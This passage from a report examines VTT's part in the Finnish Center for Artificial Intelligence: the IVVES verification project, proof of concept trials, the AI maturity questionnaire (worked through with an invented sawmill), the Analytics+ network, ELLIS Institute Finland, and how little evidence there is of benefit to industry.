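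VTT also spent two years in working groups of the international standards committee on AI. The committee later drafted ISO/IEC (2025), a specification on verifying and validating AI systems. The draft went back to the committee for more work in October 2025. VTT's influence on the specification is unclear. Plomp and van Helvoort write that VTT took an active part and got to know the procedures and topics, but they mention no text VTT contributed.

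### Language models and agents

IVVES ended a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the project's methods suit smaller models with one narrow task. VTT's warning tool works only with decision trees. Its data tool needs a clear measure of success and becomes slow on large datasets, so it would be hard to use on the text collections used to train language models. F-Secure's uncertainty measure assumes a short list of possible answers. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so its probabilities may be spread across those wordings even when the meaning is certain.

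Checks outside the model should carry over better, because developers can limit what an agent may do, monitor its failures or compare the answers of several models without knowing how the models work. Testing the whole system also matters more for agents, because small error rates compound over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the agent completes it without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

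Ordinary software around the model can cause some of those steps to fail. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) covers faults in the programs that connect language models to outside tools and data. It cites earlier research on bugs in machine learning software, including a 2018 study of programs written with Google's TensorFlow library. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) includes the Helsinki group's work on fault tolerance in a review of the field.

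### How IVVES was tied to FCAI

Apart from the two shared partners and the news item, the clearest link between IVVES and FCAI is FCAI's annual AI Day. Plomp and van Helvoort list IVVES presentations there in 2020, 2021 and 2022. University researchers gave the talks in 2020 and 2022, and the 2021 entry names no speaker. Philips led the project, and the money came from Business Finland, not the flagship grant. There is no evidence that FCAI planned or managed any part of the project.

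FCAI's news item suggests that even the link through VTT was loose. FCAI added information about VTT's role and a comment from van Gils in an update on 11 March 2020. Nurminen also mentioned plans there for an interest group for Finnish companies. Such a group would have suited VTT's role in FCAI, but it is unclear whether the partners ever set it up.

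## How VTT brings AI research to companies

In IVVES, VTT worked with companies that had joined the project as partners. FCAI and VTT offered other companies small trials of AI methods and a free questionnaire on how ready they were for AI. VTT also coordinated a network of firms that sell data analysis.

### Proof of concept services

A proof of concept tests something narrow, such as whether a model can find most of the cracked boards in a few thousand photographs from one sawmill. If it can, the company still needs software that runs on the production line, staff who can use it and someone to maintain it. The trial costs little compared with these, so it is a sensible time to abandon a method that does not work.

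From about 2019, FCAI advertised these trials, led by Huomo of VTT, and short-term applied research. Companies could also ask about recruiting students or training their staff, which the universities mostly handled. FCAI published no prices, standard terms or list of completed trials with the offer, so it is unclear how many companies took it up.

Companies probably paid for most of this work themselves, since VTT sells commissioned research, but some could get public money. *Shaping Finland's Digital Future* (Johannesson, Knudsen and colleagues, 2025), an outside evaluation that Business Finland commissioned, says the agency offered proof of concept grants in its AI Business programme, which ran from 2018 to 2021. It is not known whether any company spent such a grant on a trial at VTT.

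Under VTT's general terms, described in *Licensing patents, technical know-how and software*, a company that commissions a project automatically gets the patent licences it needs to use the results. A company that wanted to own those patents would presumably have to negotiate for them. VTT licenses or sells its other patents at market price, and it develops some of its inventions into start-ups through its incubator, LaunchPad. FCAI trials may have had their own terms.

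Small companies can now get proof of concept trials from Finnish AI Region, an EU-funded innovation hub. Aalto University's *Finnish AI Region Secures Second Term with Top Marks from EU* reports that the hub delivered about 270 advisory, testing and funding services in its first term and works closely with FCAI. Its ten partners include Aalto and the University of Helsinki but not VTT, so the two universities help run a service much like the one VTT coordinated for FCAI.

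### Where the AI maturity tool came from

VTT's AI maturity tool is a web questionnaire for organisations to assess how well prepared they are to use AI. It grew out of Finland's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator, which the economic affairs ministry and the industry association Technology Industries of Finland started for a two-year term to help established companies use AI. About 50 companies took part. Silo AI's *Silo.AI and Technology Industries of Finland to join forces* says a "significant amount" of them have implemented AI solutions, but gives no number. Silo AI, a Finnish AI company that had joined the accelerator, later led its operations and in 2021 extended it to other Nordic countries as the First AI Accelerator, according to Silo AI's *First AI Accelerator enters the Nordic stage*.

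In 2018 the accelerator published an index with six elements and four levels, from awareness of AI to AI as part of the organisation's identity. Some of the top levels were ambitious, such as one in which customers and partners would see AI as having the same role as humans.

*AI maturity web tool helps organisations proceed with AI* (Saari, Kuusisto and Pirttikangas, 2019) describes how VTT and the University of Oulu reworked the index, which VTT put online as a web tool in early 2019. They changed the number of levels to five, made each level a prerequisite for the next and wrote two questions for each of six dimensions. They also made strategy and management a dimension and dropped the old element on AI as a resource. None of these changes came from FCAI's research programmes, and although the tool brought companies to VTT, it did not provide them with FCAI's new methods.

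### An invented company takes the test

To use the AI maturity tool, someone at the company registers, gives some background information and picks one of five ready-made answers to each question. *Background of the AI maturity tool for the EIT Cross KIC AI* (Ylikerälä, Siltanen and Saari, 2022) lists the levels behind the answers: 0 means not existing or irrelevant, 1 preliminary or identified, 2 defined, 3 managed and 4 excellent.

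This table shows how the production manager of an invented sawmill with 150 employees might answer the questionnaire. The topics are VTT's, and the last column assumes that each dimension's score is the average of its two answers.

| Dimension | First topic | Second topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and management | AI as part of the strategy: 1 | Monitoring the benefits of AI: 0 | 0.5 |
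| Products and services | Seeking AI products and services: 1 | Effect of AI on the business: 1 | 1.0 |
| Competences and cooperation | Roles and tasks related to AI: 2 | Partner networks for AI solutions: 1 | 1.5 |
| Processes | Use of AI-based tools: 3 | Encouraging ideas for AI solutions: 2 | 2.5 |
| Data | Management of AI-related data: 1 | Data compliance with stakeholders: 1 | 1.0 |
| Technology | IT architecture for AI: 2 | Roadmap for AI development: 0 | 1.0 |

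The sawmill's overall average is 1.25. The tool immediately graphs the sawmill's scores next to the averages for all users. In October 2019 those averages ranged from 1.3 to 1.5 across the dimensions, so the sawmill would have been close to typical overall, ahead on processes and behind on strategy.

The sawmill scores lowest on strategy, but that may not be the best place to start. If it wants to detect cracked boards, its more urgent problem is probably data, because nobody has sorted the photographs or marked which ones show cracks. Saari and colleagues similarly advise that the right level depends on the business and that a company need not aim for the top in every dimension.

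VTT then suggests analysing the results, holding a workshop to agree on priorities and starting a development project. A company with an obvious project can skip the workshop. VTT stores the answers and may contact respondents to propose a discussion or further work, so the free tool also helps it find customers. This arrangement is reasonable and fits VTT's role in FCAI, but it gives VTT a commercial interest in how companies respond to a low score.

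### What a self-assessment can and cannot show

The questionnaire helps people in a company talk about the same things. If the sawmill's production manager chose 3 for the use of AI-based tools and the IT manager chose 0, using the IT manager's answer would lower the score for processes from 2.5 to 1.0 and the overall average from 1.25 to 1.0. The disagreement would be worth discussing, since one manager may not know which tools the other's staff are using.

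The same example shows how much a score depends on who answers, and nobody from outside checks the answers. The levels are also only a ranking. Moving from 0 to 1 may take an afternoon's meeting and moving from 3 to 4 may take years, but both steps count the same in an average. The tool is also built on the assumption that companies go through the levels in order, which fits badly with a company that buys a finished AI product and uses it well without much data or expertise of its own.

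Comparisons with other companies are weaker still. By the end of October 2019 the tool had just over 80 responses, about three quarters of them from Finland. Organisations chose whether to take the test, so the responses could not show how mature Finnish companies were in general. Saari and colleagues also report no test of whether companies with higher scores got more out of AI.

Aalto University's *AI Maturity Assessment* describes a different method, in which interviews with managers and key staff are used to write a survey for that organisation. This should catch problems that a standard questionnaire misses, but it takes more work, and companies are harder to compare when each answers a different survey.

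VTT's AI maturity tool found users abroad. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology, an EU body, chose it for several of its business networks, and VTT added five languages in 2021. Ylikerälä and colleagues report that in the same year, a scientist at the European Commission's research centre reviewed 13 methods for assessing digital maturity and ranked VTT's tools for digitalisation, AI and manufacturing, taken together, among the top three. The ranking reflects well on the tools' design but does not show what companies gained from using them. VTT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity Tool* was still online in February 2026 and offers the questionnaire free of charge.

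### Analytics+, a network of data analysis firms

A company that knows what it needs may still not know whom to hire. Analytics+ was meant to solve this by letting many small firms and research groups sell their skills together. It came out of HILLA, a five-year, €50 million programme to create new digital business after Nokia's mobile phone business collapsed.

Presenting the network for VTT in *Analytics+*, Tihinen (2017) said it had 30 partner companies and more than 200 experts. The customer would sign one main contract, a leading partner would assemble a team, and the experts would work under subcontracts. Companies would get new business, and researchers would get funding and data. Researchers stayed employed by their own institutions, needed a superior's permission to join and kept the right to publish. Confidentiality agreements were not to restrict later academic projects. These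 terms addressed the conflict between customers, who often want secrecy, and researchers, who need to publish.

FCAI later worked with Analytics+ to benefit its own member companies. FCAI's *The Finnish AI Ecosystem* puts the network at over 40 companies and more than 500 experts. These figures include researchers available through universities in a wider network, Allied ICT Finland, which may explain part of the increase.

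HILLA changed its name to Allied ICT Finland in 2018. *Endorsing organisations towards international business* (Sauvola, Hyysalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network brought companies together, helped them plan joint projects and found funding for them. Sauvola led HILLA, another of the researchers works at VTT, and the team studied the network by taking part in it. The study focuses on a logistics case with one large company and several smaller ones. It can show how the network operated, but not what those companies would have achieved without it.

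Analytics+ may no longer exist. FCAI's *AI ecosystem in Finland* still described it in August 2025, but with the old wording and the same 40 companies. There is no sign of recent customers, projects or events, and no published figure for how many contracts the network won.

### Membership of ELLIS Institute Finland

VTT's newest link to basic AI research is ELLIS Institute Finland. The institute officially opened in November 2025 and recruited ten principal investigators to lead research groups in its first year (FCAI, 2025). It plans to develop AI that speeds up research and product development and works better with people. It is Europe's second ELLIS institute, after the one in Tübingen, Germany. The Ministry of Education and Culture, universities and private donors pay for the new professorships. FCAI's director, Kaski, also directs the institute.

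VTT's announcement that it had joined is undated. VTT wrote in it that the first international researchers had already started work, which suggests a date of 2025 or 2026. VTT's stated task is to turn the institute's results into applications. However, the only application it describes is its own use of AI to develop new materials, and it names no company or joint project.

The membership gives VTT a connection to university research that does not depend on FCAI's flagship grant. VTT also shares its premises on the Otaniemi campus with a centre that helps people use the LUMI supercomputer, which could be convenient for companies. It is too early to expect products from these arrangements.

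### Evidence of benefits to industry

The most favourable figures come from a review of the first six flagships' first two years. The Academy of Finland's *Business partners pleased with cooperation in Finnish Research Flagships* (2022) reports that the flagships contributed to 160 start-ups, produced nearly 200 patents and gained more than 800 new business partners in that time. They also received more than twice as much money from companies as from the Academy's flagship grants, which is fairly good evidence of demand because companies seldom pay for research they expect to be useless.

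However, the published totals combine FCAI with flagships on subjects such as 6G networks, photonics and cancer medicine, with no separate figure for FCAI or for VTT's part in it. In the same review, 94% of the stakeholders surveyed strongly agreed that the flagships stood for close cooperation with business and society. These stakeholders already worked with the flagships, and their answers about cooperation don't show whether it brought financial benefits.

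It is also hard to tell what the flagship grant changed. The grant made up only about 3% of FCAI's funding in 2019–20, and FCAI spends over 90% of it on hiring researchers, so other sources must have funded most work with companies. Research on the flagships' topics was already more influential than the world average before the grants began, according to the Academy of Finland's *Strong scientific publishing and collaboration in competence clusters*. Industry links may also have been strong by then, since VTT had customers long before FCAI existed.

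FCAI's own examples have similar problems. It lists companies that its researchers founded, including Ekahau and ZenRobotics, but both are older than FCAI. It reports that 70% of respondents found useful new contacts at its annual AI Day, based on surveys from 2017 and 2018, before or just after VTT joined. FCAI also says VTT contributed expertise to 30% of commercialised Finnish innovations, but this figure covers all of VTT's fields, not just AI.

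Johannesson and colleagues' evaluation of Business Finland's AI Business programme is the closest thing to an independent study. The programme put €132.8 million into 309 projects, far more than FCAI's flagship grant. It worked with FCAI to influence EU policy on AI, but the evaluators did not estimate FCAI's effect on companies. Nearly all the survey respondents found the programme useful, but only 18 of the 204 people invited completed the survey. The evaluators also chose not to ask for individual companies' exports, turnover and staff numbers, because they thought it was too soon for a significant effect. If the gains from a programme this large are so uncertain, FCAI's are unlikely to show up in national figures.

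In spring 2026, 55% of Finnish enterprises used AI, up 17 percentage points in a year, as did 83% of those with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The agency's Finnish release, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), reports that the share ranged from 32% in construction to 96% in publishing and information technology. The most common uses were analysing text and generating images, video or sound. Companies can buy ready-made products for all of these, which probably explains more of the growth than FCAI's work does.

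Business Finland also provided public funding for company projects. Its generative AI campaign, which ran from May 2024 to June 2026, included more than 250 AI projects (Sorsa and Neffling, 2026, *Over 250 AI projects in two years*).

VTT still has plenty to do. Only 27% of enterprises have documented guidelines or practices for using AI, about half the share that use it. In a survey by the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK 2026), three quarters of the responding member companies used AI or machine learning, mostly to make existing work more efficient, and only 11% were creating new business with it. To show that VTT's work in FCAI made a difference, the partners would need to record which companies tried a method from FCAI's research and which were still using it a year later. No such record is publicly available.
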